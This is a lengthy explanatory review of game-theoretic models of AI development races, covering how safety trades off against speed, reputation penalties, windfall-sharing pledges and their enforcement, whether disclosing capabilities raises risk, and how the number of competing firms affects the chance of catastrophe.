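Safety agreements may not reduce the incentive to race. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan argues that the accord could lower the risk by increasing safety work but would not slow the companies down, because each would still gain as much from going faster.

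### Choosing technology that rewards caution

Armstrong and colleagues were less optimistic about changing μ, which they thought depended mainly on the technology. They advised directing research towards approaches where a team gains little by taking risks.

Researchers can achieve a similar effect by reducing how much safety slows development. If full safety reduced a team's speed by half a point instead of one, differences in capability would be twice as large relative to that loss, which is equivalent to doubling μ. For two teams with public information, e = 1 and μ = 1, the risk would fall from 67 to 42 per cent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends work of this kind. One of its examples is an AI agent that explains its reasoning in a form people can read, which might make the agent slower. Improving the agent's performance would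 reduce what developers give up by choosing this safer design.

If safety research becomes more productive, teams may use some of the benefit to go faster. In Gan's model, a 25 per cent increase in its productivity would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if teams kept the same pace. Because they speed up, the chance falls only to 66 per cent.

### Does safety only cost speed?

In the racing model, the only downside for a team that skimps on safety is a higher chance of disaster. Critics object that the model includes the developer's savings but leaves out its other losses. Carmakers fit air bags partly because their customers want them, and a software company known for accidents and privacy breaches will lose business. Askell and colleagues note that customers may pay less for unsafe products, victims may sue, and governments may respond with burdensome regulation.

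*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this effect in a different race model. A team that ignores precautions has some chance of being found out, in which case nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing.

A small change to the original game shows how much reputation could matter. Suppose the winner loses business in proportion to the safety it gave up, and a winner with no precautions at all loses a fraction b of the prize. With no information, the same balance of gains and costs as before gives

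**s = [b + μ(1 + b)/n]/(e + b)**

or 1 if the result is higher. Two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5 would choose safety of 0.5 without this penalty. If b is 0.5, they choose 0.875, and the risk falls from 50 per cent to 12.5. Reputation also stops safety from disappearing when the teams are almost equal. As μ approaches zero, safety in this example falls to 0.5 instead of 0.

But b may be very small in the race the model describes. Reputation restrains a company that needs future customers. Askell and colleagues argue that if AI advances in a sudden leap, the winner could gain such a large advantage that it no longer depends on customers' opinions, and courts might be unable to enforce judgments against it. Very rapid progress would also make the race more like a single game than a repeated one, giving companies less opportunity to build trust or punish bad behaviour. A severe enough disaster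 would leave no customers or courts to respond.

Reputation also has limits in ordinary markets. Customers can't easily judge the safety of a complex AI system, many of the people it harms may never have bought it, and companies can hide accidents. Askell and colleagues suggest that industries such as pharmaceuticals avoid a race to the bottom because regulation, liability and market pressure are better established there. The objection is therefore strongest when development is gradual and companies sell a series of products whose failures are visible. It is much weaker for a danger that first appears in the system that wins the race.

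The Google DeepMind paper says that developers can sometimes find designs that improve both safety and performance. This alone does not overturn the model. As Askell and colleagues point out, safety work that adds some speed still slows a team down if the same money and effort would have added more speed elsewhere.

If some precautions really didn't slow a team down, every team would take them, since dropping them would add risk without improving its chance of winning. These precautions would therefore set a minimum level of safety. For example, suppose the first half of full safety doesn't slow a team down, and each unit beyond that slows it as much as before. Five teams with no information, e = 1 and μ = 0.5 would raise their safety from 0.1 to 0.5, cutting the risk from 90 to 50 per cent. But two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 0.8 would choose 0.8 with or without the change, because their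 decision still depends on the precautions that slow them down.

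## An agreement to share the winnings

Rivals can lower their enmity by agreeing in advance to give away part of the prize, even if they still dislike one another. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed such a contract for AI companies. A company that signs it promises to donate part of its profits if they ever reach roughly 1 per cent of the world's economic output. The proposal was mainly meant to spread the wealth from AI and support people who lose their jobs to it. In 2021, Bova and colleagues added the clause to the racing model and found that it could also make the race safer.

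Their version adds two quantities. The pledge, τ, is the share of the prize that the winner gives to good causes. **Donation enmity**, d, measures how much a team dislikes where that money goes, on the same scale as ordinary enmity. A team with d = 0 values donated money as highly as money it keeps, while a team with d = 1 thinks the donation is as bad as a disaster.

### What a pledge does to enmity

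Suppose the winner's AI works. The winner keeps 1 − τ of the prize at full value and gives away τ, which is worth only 1 − d per unit to it. A loser values what the winner keeps at 1 − e per unit, and what the winner donates at 1 − d. So the two outcomes are worth:

- winning: (1 − τ) + τ(1 − d) = 1 − τd
- losing: (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d) = 1 − τd − e(1 − τ)

The difference between them is e(1 − τ), where it used to be e. But winning is also worth less than before, so a team that cuts safety is now risking a smaller prize. Dividing the difference by the new value of winning gives

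**effective enmity = e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd)**

The rest of the game stays the same, because multiplying every payoff by 1 − τd doesn't change any team's best choice. With public information, the leader's safety is therefore the capability gap divided by effective enmity, up to 1. If e = 0.5, d = 0.4 and the teams pledge half the prize, effective enmity is 0.31. A leader with a gap of 0.2 then chooses safety of 0.64, compared with 0.4 without the pledge.

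At d = 1 the pledge has no effect on safety. The donated money is worthless to both the winner and the loser, so the pledge doesn't change how bad losing is relative to winning.

### When a full pledge pays

The main example in the 2021 paper has two teams, with μ = 2 and e = 0.5. They sign before they know anyone's capability, and learn all the capabilities before they choose their safety levels. These are calculations from the published formulas:

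| Share pledged, τ | Disaster risk if d = 0.4 | Expected payoff if d = 0.2 | Expected payoff if d = 0.4 | Expected payoff if d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.578 |
| 0.25 | 19% | 0.622 | 0.574 | 0.527 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 0.672 | 0.575 | 0.478 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 0.731 | 0.582 | 0.434 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.400 |

With a full pledge, winning is worth no more than losing, so every team takes full precautions. Each then gets 1 − d, whoever wins. Signing pays if this is at least what a team could expect without a pledge, so the highest donation enmity at which teams will sign a full pledge is

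**limit = 1 − expected payoff without a pledge**

In the example, average safety without a pledge is 0.771. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 0.5 to the loser, and each team wins half the time, so a team's expected payoff is 0.771 × 0.75, or 0.578. This puts the limit at 0.42, which Bova and colleagues give as 0.4.

Part of this willingness to sign has nothing to do with safety. Even with no danger, the expected payoff would be 0.75 and teams would accept donation enmity of up to 0.25, because a certain loss of less than 0.25 is better than an even chance of losing 0.5. The remaining 0.17 of acceptable enmity comes from avoiding disasters. A team that doubts the danger will therefore be harder to persuade than the formula suggests.

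Near the limit, a modest pledge can be worse for the teams than none. At d = 0.4, pledging a quarter or half of the prize lowers the risk but leaves both teams slightly worse off, and only a much larger pledge makes them better off. The sample rates that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched are far lower than that. They reach 50 per cent only on profits above a tenth of world output, and a company earning 2 per cent of world output would give away about 10 per cent of its profits. In the example, a 10 per cent pledge at d = 0.4 would lower the risk from 22.9 to 21.6 per cent.

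Generous sharing is also needed in a different kind of model. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) models two rivals deciding when to deploy an AI that may still be unsafe. A disaster would hurt both equally, so fear of it gives neither a reason to let the other go first. Tan calculates how much of the prize the loser must receive to keep the rivals from deploying earlier than is best for them jointly. The loser needs a third if each rival's expected loss from a disaster equals the cost of deploying the AI, and 48 per cent if the expected loss is ten times that cost.

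### Why danger makes signing more attractive

A full pledge is worth 1 − d to a team however dangerous the race would otherwise have been. Racing without one is worth less when the race is more dangerous, so the limit rises. Changing one feature of the example at a time gives these calculated limits:

| Race | Limit on donation enmity |
|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0.42 |
| Three teams | 0.54 |
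| Five teams | 0.67 |
| Capability spread of 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Enmity of 1 | 0.71 |

In this case, with three or more teams, the limit on how much they can dislike the causes and still sign is higher than their enmity. They could sign even if they would rather a rival kept the money than have it donated, because the gain in safety outweighs their dislike of the causes.

Bova and colleagues warn policymakers against making a race more dangerous in order to encourage signing. If the negotiations then failed, or produced only a weak clause, everyone could end up worse off.

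### Signing before or after teams know their capabilities

Teams that sign early do not know who will win. In a late agreement they know every capability, including who is ahead, so the leader has to want the clause for its own sake. (If the leader gains from it, so do the others.)

Let s be the safety level the leader would choose without a pledge. The smallest pledge that makes it choose full safety is

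τ = (1 − s)/(1 − ds)

and the leader gains from this pledge as long as d is below 1/(1 + s). That limit is never less than 0.5.

In the earlier example of teams A and B, with enmity of 0.5, A chooses safety of 0.6 without a pledge. If d is 0.4, the smallest sufficient pledge is 53 per cent of the prize. With that pledge, A's expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.79, B's rises from 0.3 to 0.55, and the chance of disaster falls from 40 per cent to zero. A late clause can set a smaller pledge than an early one because the teams know how large the gap is and need not pledge more than it requires.

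In the two-team example, the late limit averages 0.59 over all the capabilities the teams might draw, compared with 0.42 for an early pledge. The late limit is usually higher, though it can be somewhat lower when enmity is high and there are many teams. Bova and colleagues conclude that early promises are credible, because teams will usually still prefer the clause they signed to no clause once they learn their capabilities.

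Their formulas do not support this for a full pledge. The late limit applies to a clause fitted to the actual gap, whereas a team that signed early has made a full pledge. At d = 0.4, the leader gets 0.6 if it stays in and s if the clause collapses, so it wants to leave whenever s would be above 0.6. In the two-team example, this happens in 72 per cent of races. In 56 per cent of all races, the leader would have chosen full safety anyway, so any pledge only reduces its winnings.

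If the leader could leave openly before the teams chose their safety levels, safety would suffer less than one might expect, because the leader would leave only when its lead already made it fairly careful. In the same example, the calculated risk is about 3 per cent, compared with 23 per cent without a clause. The good causes would lose most, because they would receive nothing in most races.

### Getting everyone to sign

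A safer race benefits every team, including those that haven't pledged to share their winnings, so each team would like its rivals to pledge while it keeps its own. Bova and colleagues address this by making the agreement take effect only if every team signs, an arrangement economists call an assurance contract. No team risks being the only one to give up its prize, and each only has to compare a race in which every team has pledged with one in which none has.

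The condition that every competitor must sign also addresses O'Keefe and colleagues' worry that investors might move their money to companies outside a partial agreement. But a single refusal, or a single project that nobody knew about, would keep the clause from taking effect, and the model has no way to add a team that enters the race later. The 2021 paper leaves competitors other than companies, and agreements across borders, to future research. It also leaves out teams that know only their own capability, since rivals could then infer something about a team's strength from its willingness to sign.

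### What the winner can share, and with whom

In the model, the winner can divide the prize and hand it over. Money can be shared this way, but O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause would distribute the profits from advanced AI and leave control of it in private hands. A state that fears domination by a rival may care much more about control than about profits. If half the prize's value were control that the winner could not share, pledging all the money would mean pledging only half the prize. At d = 0.4, the risk in the two-team example would then be 15 per cent instead of zero.

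Donation enmity also depends on who chooses the causes. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that in practice the winning company's managers would probably decide where the money went. Many technology executives have strong and opposing political views, so the prospect of a rival spending trillions on its favourite causes could make them race harder.

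The 2021 model can't show this effect because it gives the winner and the losers the same donation enmity, but it is simple to let them differ. Suppose the winner values money it directs as highly as money it keeps, while its rival's donation enmity is 0.7. A full pledge then raises effective enmity from 0.5 to 0.7 and the risk in the example from 23 to 31 per cent. As a remedy, the post's author proposes that all the companies agree on the same beneficiaries beforehand. A commenter objected that the original proposal already involved trusts outside the developer's control. The post's author replied that they knew of no company that had set up a legally binding trust of this kind.

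Companies have since begun to make their own promises. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to commit 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund if its stockholders approve. The fund would be part of the company, and Anthropic had given few details about which organisations it would support. Its rivals have made no matching commitment. Even if both teams in the example pledged 5 per cent at d = 0.4, the risk would fall by less than one percentage point.

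### Holding the winner to its promise

The analysis so far assumes that the winner keeps its pledge. Once a team has won and its AI works, its safety level is settled and it no longer needs its rivals to be careful, so it would rather keep the money unless d is 0. If the other teams expect this, they will race as if there were no pledges. If they think there is an even chance that the winner will pay, a full pledge has the same effect on the race as a reliable pledge of half.

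Gan similarly concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slower would not hold. Sharing the winnings reduces the gain from speeding up, but it postpones the temptation to break the agreement until after the race, when the winner may be very hard to punish.

*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, written by a law student about English law, explains why breaking the contract could be cheaper than honouring it. A company that honours the contract is certain to pay, while one that breaks it may pay nothing and at worst will probably owe what it promised plus legal fees. If the case came to court before the profits arrived, a judge might consider them too speculative to count towards damages. The company could also sell its technology early to a buyer outside the agreement, and a court would not normally undo the sale if the buyer had acted in good faith.

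O'Keefe and colleagues argued that the price of such a sale would count as profit, so the seller would owe a donation on it and would gain nothing unless the buyer overpaid. This safeguard works best when the buyer pays the full value of a proven system. If the sale took place years before the system was proven, the price might be too low to trigger much of a donation.

The law student suggests letting a panel of experts set the damages. The student also suggests promising shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique. Neither is certain to work. For example, a company would try to appoint experts who doubted that a windfall was likely. O'Keefe and colleagues propose further safeguards, such as giving the recipients part-ownership of the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court. They accept that a company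 rich enough to owe these sums might still find a loophole or corrupt the people meant to enforce the contract.

Bova and colleagues reply that companies have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit themselves, because they have so much to gain from a working clause. That is true before the race, when any of them might lose. But their reply leaves open how companies could bind a winner that has become more powerful than the courts, and the 2021 model includes no mechanism for doing so.

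## Whether knowing capabilities makes the race more dangerous

In the "Racing to the Precipice" model, the race is always safest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Once teams know their own capabilities, learning everyone else's can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on enmity and the spread of capability. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas therefore support only part of the paper's best-known claim, stated in the abstract, that the danger grows "the more teams know about each others' capabilities", and about their own.

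These are the calculated risks for two teams with e = 0.5:

| Spread, μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5/3 | 0% | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

More knowledge does not always mean more danger, since the risk rises from left to right only in the last row.

### Why ignorance is safest

The no-information case comes out safest for any number of teams and any enmity above zero. Leaving aside the cap at 1, the winner's safety averages:

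- μ/(en) with no information
- nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] with private information
- μ/[(n + 1)e] with public information

The no-information average is larger than the public one because it divides μ by en instead of en + e. It is larger than the private one because n + 1 − e is always positive. Capping safety at 1 doesn't change this order. With private or public information, the cap only lowers the average, since some winners' safety levels would otherwise exceed 1. With no information, every team has the same safety level, so a race that reaches the cap has no risk.

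Ignorance makes the race safer because no team knows that it is weak. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that each of two ignorant states has an even chance of being the laggard, so it can't tell whether cutting corners would help or harm it. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, both teams choose full safety when neither knows its capability. A team that knows its capability is only 0.1 chooses safety of 0.07, because it expects to lose nearly every race. Stronger teams then have to cut safety to stay ahead of such rivals, and even a team with capability 0.9 lowers its safety to 0.6.

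All the teams would be better off if none of them learned its capability, but each has a reason to find out. Suppose team A secretly learns that its capability is 0, while team B knows nothing and stays at full safety. A cannot win at full safety, and its payoff from losing is 0.5. If it cuts its safety to 0.75, it wins a quarter of the time and its expected payoff rises to 0.56. Averaged over all the capabilities A might have, secretly learning its own raises its expected payoff by about 0.01. But if both teams learn their own capabilities, and each knows the other has too, their expected payoffs fall from 0.75 to 0.33.

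This makes the safest case hard to preserve, and today's laboratories are probably no longer in it, so the practical choice is between private and public information.

### Weak winners and close rivals

With private information, a weak winner is dangerous however far behind its rivals are. The most capable team wins, so the winner is below the full-safety threshold of en − e + 1 only if every team is. Once μ, the spread of capabilities, is above that threshold, this happens with probability ((en − e + 1)/μ)ⁿ. The risk therefore falls as 1/μⁿ, so with two teams, doubling μ cuts it to a quarter.

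With public information, the leading team gives up safety whenever its lead over the second team is smaller than e, even when both are very capable. For large μ, this happens with probability of about en/μ. The lead in those races is almost equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and e, so their average risk is about a half, and the overall risk is about en/(2μ). The risk falls only as 1/μ because a winner is dangerous if just one rival is close, whereas under private information every team has to be weak.

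For two teams with e = 0.5, widening the spread from 5 to 10 lowers the risk from 3 to 0.75 per cent with private information and from 9.7 to 4.9 per cent with public information. When the spread is wide enough, private information is always safer than public information.

Private information makes the race dangerous when the spread of capabilities is small, because a team's safety can't exceed its capability, however friendly the teams are. A team that took more precautions than that would have a negative score and lose even to the weakest possible team, which takes no precautions and scores 0.

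Public information removes this limit because the leader's safety then depends on its lead. At e = 0.5, a leader with capability 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.33 when capabilities are private. If they are public and its rival's capability is only 0.1, it can choose 0.8.

If the leader's capability is below 1 + e, public information makes a two-team race safer when the gap between the teams exceeds e/(1 + e) of the leader's capability. At e = 0.5, that is a third. The second team is equally likely to be anywhere below the leader, so the gap is large enough in two-thirds of these races. A leader above 1 + e would choose full safety with private information anyway, so revealing capabilities can only lower its safety or leave it unchanged. As the spread of capabilities widens, more leaders exceed 1 + e, and private information eventually becomes safer overall.

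### Where the order changes

For two teams, the public-information risk simplifies to e/μ − e²/(3μ²) when μ is at least e. The private-information risk is (1 + e)²/(3μ²) when μ is at least 1 + e. Setting the two equal and multiplying by 3μ² gives

(1 + e)² = 3eμ − e²

and so

**crossover: μ = [(1 + e)² + e²]/(3e)**

At e = 0.5 this is 2.5/1.5, or 5/3, where both risks are 27 per cent.

The expression holds only if the result is at least 1 + e, which requires e to be no more than about 0.618. When enmity is higher, the crossover comes at a smaller spread, where the private-information risk is 1 − 2μ/[3(1 + e)]. Setting this equal to the public-information risk gives

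(1 − e/μ)³ = (1 − e)/(1 + e)

and so

**crossover: μ = e/[1 − ((1 − e)/(1 + e))^(1/3)]**

Public information is safer below the crossover and private information is safer above it:

| Enmity, e | Crossover, μ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.07 |
| 0.25 | 2.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 |
| 0.75 | 1.57 |
| 0.9 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 1 |

At maximum enmity (e = 1), the two cases are equally dangerous up to μ = 1, and public information is more dangerous above that. This is the only level of enmity at which public information is never safer.

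Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of their paper that public information can be safer when μ and e are both low. The exception is wider than that suggests, because it covers some range of μ for every enmity below 1. It also extends beyond two teams. For any number of teams, public information is safer if e is below 1 and μ is at most e. With five teams and e = 0.5, it is safer until μ reaches about 1.94.

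Emery-Xu and colleagues include luck in their model and find that it can change the order again. They also give a crossover for the race without luck, which matches the low-enmity expression above except that it has (1 + e)³ instead of (1 + e)². The cube looks like a misprint, because at e = 0.5 it would put the crossover at μ = 2.42, but the original formulas already make public information more dangerous at μ = 2.

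When enmity between teams is low, making capabilities public can greatly reduce the risk and can raise it only slightly, but at maximum enmity it can only raise the risk. For two teams with e = 0.1 and μ = 1, the risk is 39 per cent with private information and 10 per cent with public information. At that enmity, making capabilities public never adds more than 0.6 of a percentage point, whatever the spread. At e = 1 and μ = 5, it raises the risk from 5 to 19 per cent.

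### Information hazards

Armstrong and colleagues call their result an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help somebody cause it. One example is the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. The information in the racing model is less obviously dangerous, because the teams learn only how their capabilities compare, not how to build anything.

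The move from no information to private information fits well with what Bostrom calls an "unveiling hazard", which threatens arrangements that depend on shared ignorance. People buy insurance together because they don't know which of them will need it, and the arrangement can collapse if they find out. Similarly, teams that don't know their own capability are careful because each might turn out to be the strongest and have the most to lose from a dangerous victory.

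Below the crossover, however, moving from private to public information would make the race safer, because the race is most dangerous when each team knows only its own capabilities. This is an example of Bostrom's point that the danger sometimes lies in partial information, in which case the best response may be to provide more.

Later writers have not always kept this distinction. In a footnote to a paper on openness in AI development, Bostrom (2017) cites the model as one in which more transparency about capabilities would, on average, make the race worse. Bova and colleagues write, more accurately, that more knowledge "can" raise the risk.

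### Whether to keep capabilities secret

Armstrong and colleagues doubted that outsiders could do much about what teams know. They advised any outsiders who could to encourage more sharing when capability matters little and enmity is low, and secrecy when capability matters more or enmity is higher.

Following this advice requires an estimate of both e and μ, and nobody has measured either for a real race. For two teams with e = 0.5, keeping capabilities secret when they should be public adds up to 15 percentage points to the risk, while publishing them when they should be secret adds at most 7.5. Someone who thought enmity was moderate but had no idea of the spread would therefore have some reason to favour openness. With bitter rivals, the same reasoning favours secrecy.

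Sharing knowledge of capabilities is also different from sharing the methods behind them. A laboratory could publish its test results without publishing how it achieved them. Bostrom argues that if everyone has the same algorithms or source code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so the race becomes closer. In the model, that lowers μ, which raises the risk.

#### What past races suggest

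Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast the space race with South Africa's nuclear programme. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957. The United States, which was close behind, then gave its own satellite programme new priority and launched its first satellite four months later. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, without prompting its rivals to do the same.

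Emery-Xu and colleagues use the race to build intercontinental missiles as their main example of dangerous secrecy. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted in 1957 about his country's missile production but never proved his claims. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. In 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. The researchers conclude that a credible disclosure of Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race.

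This case is weaker than it looks because the Americans were responding to a bluff, whereas teams in the model hold correct beliefs about the probabilities. The Americans also kept building after they learned the truth, reaching more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The atomic bomb may be a better example. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But the researchers picked these cases to illustrate a theory, so we can't tell from them how often secrecy or openness makes a race safer.

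#### What laboratories reveal today

The situation of AI companies falls between the private-information and public-information cases. *Cooperating against Catastrophe (2026)* notes that the capabilities of deployed systems are public, while those of internal systems are often private, and it models this as a delay before rivals can observe an advance. Companies therefore know roughly how they compared some time ago, but may be wrong about who is ahead now.

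A laboratory can also reveal its progress without meaning to. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a laboratory that has found proof of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning helps others protect themselves, but it also suggests that the laboratory is advanced, and a rival that thinks it can still catch up may speed up. Advanced laboratories have more to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. In an illustrative calculation, 18 per cent of advanced laboratories with such evidence issue a warning, compared with 28 per cent of the others, and 61 per cent of warnings cause the rival to accelerate.

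In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded its programme giving trusted users access to models for cybersecurity. Ding cautions that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. The evidence of a response is clearer in mathematics, where OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

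In Ding's model, warnings still reduce the overall risk when a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, even though they sometimes speed up the rival. Controlling who receives the information works better than silence. When laboratories can also report confidentially to the people who would fix the problem, the share of public warnings that cause a rival to accelerate falls from 61 to 8 per cent in the same calculation, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much.

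#### Secrecy and trust

Armstrong and colleagues qualify their advice in a footnote, noting that secrecy can hinder trust and so make it harder for teams to reach an agreement if they need one. This could easily outweigh the benefit of secrecy. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 2, keeping capabilities private lowers the risk from 23 to 19 per cent. Openness would lower it just as much if the trust it built reduced enmity from 0.5 to 0.4. With μ = 5, however, enmity would have to fall to about 0.15, which is much more to expect from openness alone.

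Some agreements, such as a late windfall clause and the knowledge-sharing pacts that Stafford and Trager study, also depend on knowing the gap between rivals. Rivals that hide their capabilities would struggle to tell whether such a pact could work.

Secrecy also has disadvantages outside the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* warns that racing is likely to encourage secrecy, which would make a robust public debate about the risks harder. Bostrom argues that openness about capabilities helps society prepare and could direct more money to safety work when the danger is close. His earlier work on information hazards gives a reason to be suspicious of those who recommend secrecy, which is that policies restricting information have often served special interests. A laboratory that refuses to disclose its progress may be trying to avoid a race to the bottom, but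 it would have commercial reasons to refuse anyway.

Teams can be open about some things while keeping others private. Bostrom generally favours openness about an AI project's values, goals and governance. This might build trust, which in the model would lower the enmity between teams (e) without revealing how close the race is.

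## Whether more teams make the race more dangerous

Adding a team never lowers the average risk when teams have no information or public information. With private information it sometimes does.

When teams know nothing about capability, they all choose a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, so safety starts to fall once n exceeds μ/e. With e = 0.5 and μ = 3, up to six teams take full precautions. The risk of disaster is 14 per cent with seven teams and 40 per cent with ten. Extra rivals don't change what a team gains from a small cut in safety, but they make the team less likely to win, and its cut raises the risk of disaster only if it wins.

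With public information, the leader's safety depends on its lead, and teams in the same range tend to be closer together when there are more of them. The average lead is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. A newcomer can still make a particular race safer if it is far ahead of everyone else.

### Two teams against five

These are the calculated risks with private information and e = 0.5:

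| Spread, μ | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| 2 | 19% | 25% | 44% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 7.4% | 16.7% |
| 3.78 | 5.2% | 3.7% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.75% | 0.20% | 0.04% |

When the spread μ is at least 3, the risk is 0.75/μ² for two teams and 40.5/μ⁵ for five. These risks are equal, at about 5 per cent, when μ³ = 54, or μ is about 3.8. At larger spreads, five teams are safer than two.

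With private information, only a weak winner is dangerous, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. But a team with more rivals gives up more safety at any given capability. A team takes full precautions once its capability reaches 1.5 if there are two teams, or 3 if there are five. At μ = 3, all five teams are therefore certain to be below their threshold, while both of two teams are below theirs only a quarter of the time. At μ = 6, the chance that every team is below its threshold is 1 in 32 with five teams and 1 in 16 with two.

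Adding teams sometimes reduces the risk, but only slightly. At e = 0.5, going from two teams to five can raise the risk by as much as 27 percentage points but lower it by at most 1.7.

Armstrong and colleagues write that extra teams will "certainly" make matters worse when the spread is small. Their own formulas contradict this when enmity is very low. As long as no team is capable enough for full safety, adding one team to a race of n raises the risk only if e(n² + n + 1) is greater than 1. Adding a third team therefore raises the risk only if enmity is above 1/7. With e = 0.05 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 68 per cent for two teams and 65 per cent for five. Teams that hardly mind losing barely react to new rivals. The best of five teams is also usually more capable than the best of two, so it can take more precautions.

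### Merging teams

Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. Splitting a team would help only in rare cases, and the halves would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities.

In the model, a merger only reduces the number of teams, n, by one. The merged team draws a single capability from the same range as every other team, as if one partner had closed down and the other had carried on alone. Real partners would combine their staff, chips and ideas, so the effect of a real merger depends on which teams merge.

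Suppose a third team, C, joins teams A and B from the earlier example. Their capabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, all public, and enmity is 0.5. Without a merger, the risk is 40 per cent. The calculated risks after each possible merger are:

| Merger | Merged team keeps the better capability | Capabilities add up |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20% | 0% |
| A and C | 40% | 0% |
| B and C | 40% | 60% |

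A merger between the two leading teams widens the gap behind them. A merger between the two teams chasing A changes nothing if the merged team is only as capable as B. If they pool their strength, they overtake A by a narrow margin, which is more dangerous than if they had stayed separate.

The published formulas can therefore overstate how much a merger reduces the risk. With five teams, public information, e = 1 and μ = 1, they give a risk of 83 per cent before a merger and 80 per cent after. If two teams chosen at random merged and kept the better capability, the risk would average 82 per cent, but it would fall to 67 per cent if the two leaders merged.

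A merger could also change the enmity between the remaining teams. With no information, safety depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams (e × n), so going from three teams to two leaves safety unchanged if the outside team's fear of the merged team raises enmity by half.

### When any team can cause the disaster

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that two competitors are the worst case and adding more makes everyone more careful.

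In this model, each player develops its own version of a risky technology and decides how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and improve the player's chance of winning. But if any player loosens them beyond some unknown limit, a disaster hits everyone. The risk depends only on the least careful player, so anyone stricter gives up power without making anyone safer. All the players end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the player who most wants to win.

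Suppose the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from a disaster, and a player with twice a rival's power is eight times as likely to win. Under Polborn's formula, the chance of disaster then falls from 6.7 per cent with two players to 4.5 per cent with five and 2.6 per cent with ten. If the outcome depends much more strongly on power, the figures are 42, 32 and 21 per cent. All these figures are for the safest equilibrium in each case. There is always another equilibrium in which every player is completely reckless, since no player can lower the risk alone.

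Extra players have this effect because a small gain in power is less likely to decide a contest with many players, while the danger to the risk-taker stays the same. In the original model, a team's recklessness causes harm only if that team wins, so extra rivals also reduce the harm a team expects from its own recklessness. If Polborn's players suffered from their own risk-taking only when they won, adding players would make that contest more dangerous too.

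Which assumption is better depends on the kind of disaster. Polborn's model is closer to the present situation, in which several laboratories have systems of similar ability in use at once and an accident could come from any of them. The original assumption is more suitable if the danger comes from the first system powerful enough to end the race. Polborn's result also assumes that new players are no more eager to win than the most eager existing one. If a third player who valued winning twice as highly as the others joined the first example, the chance of disaster would rise from 6.7 to 11 per cent.

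### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

A year later, Polborn and two co-authors returned to the question in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). They model firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work, and assume that only the first arrival matters. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and the industry's total resources are fixed. They find that splitting this total among more firms shifts resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous when it does.

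*Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), the abstract of a seminar on an earlier version of the work, describes a game in which completion times are random, so spending more on speed improves a firm's chances without guaranteeing a win. The risk of catastrophe depends on the winner's ratio of speed to safety. If a catastrophe occurs, every firm suffers a large loss; otherwise, the winner takes a prize.

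Adding firms to this race has two opposing effects on each firm's incentive to hurry. Each firm has fewer resources and less influence over who wins, which weakens the incentive. But a firm's own haste harms it only if it wins, and more rivals make winning less likely, which strengthens the incentive. The second effect only partly offsets the first, but total speed and the chance of catastrophe still rise because each firm puts a larger share of its smaller budget into speed.

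In a simplified version of the game, each firm's chance of arriving first is proportional to what it spends on speed, and its AI's chance of disaster equals the share of its budget spent on speed. Success is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, and every firm loses 1 if there is a disaster. Each of n equal firms then spends a share of (n − 1)/(3n − 1) on speed, which is 20 per cent with two firms, 25 per cent with three and 29 per cent with five. Because the firms' combined budget is fixed, their total spending on speed rises in the same proportion.

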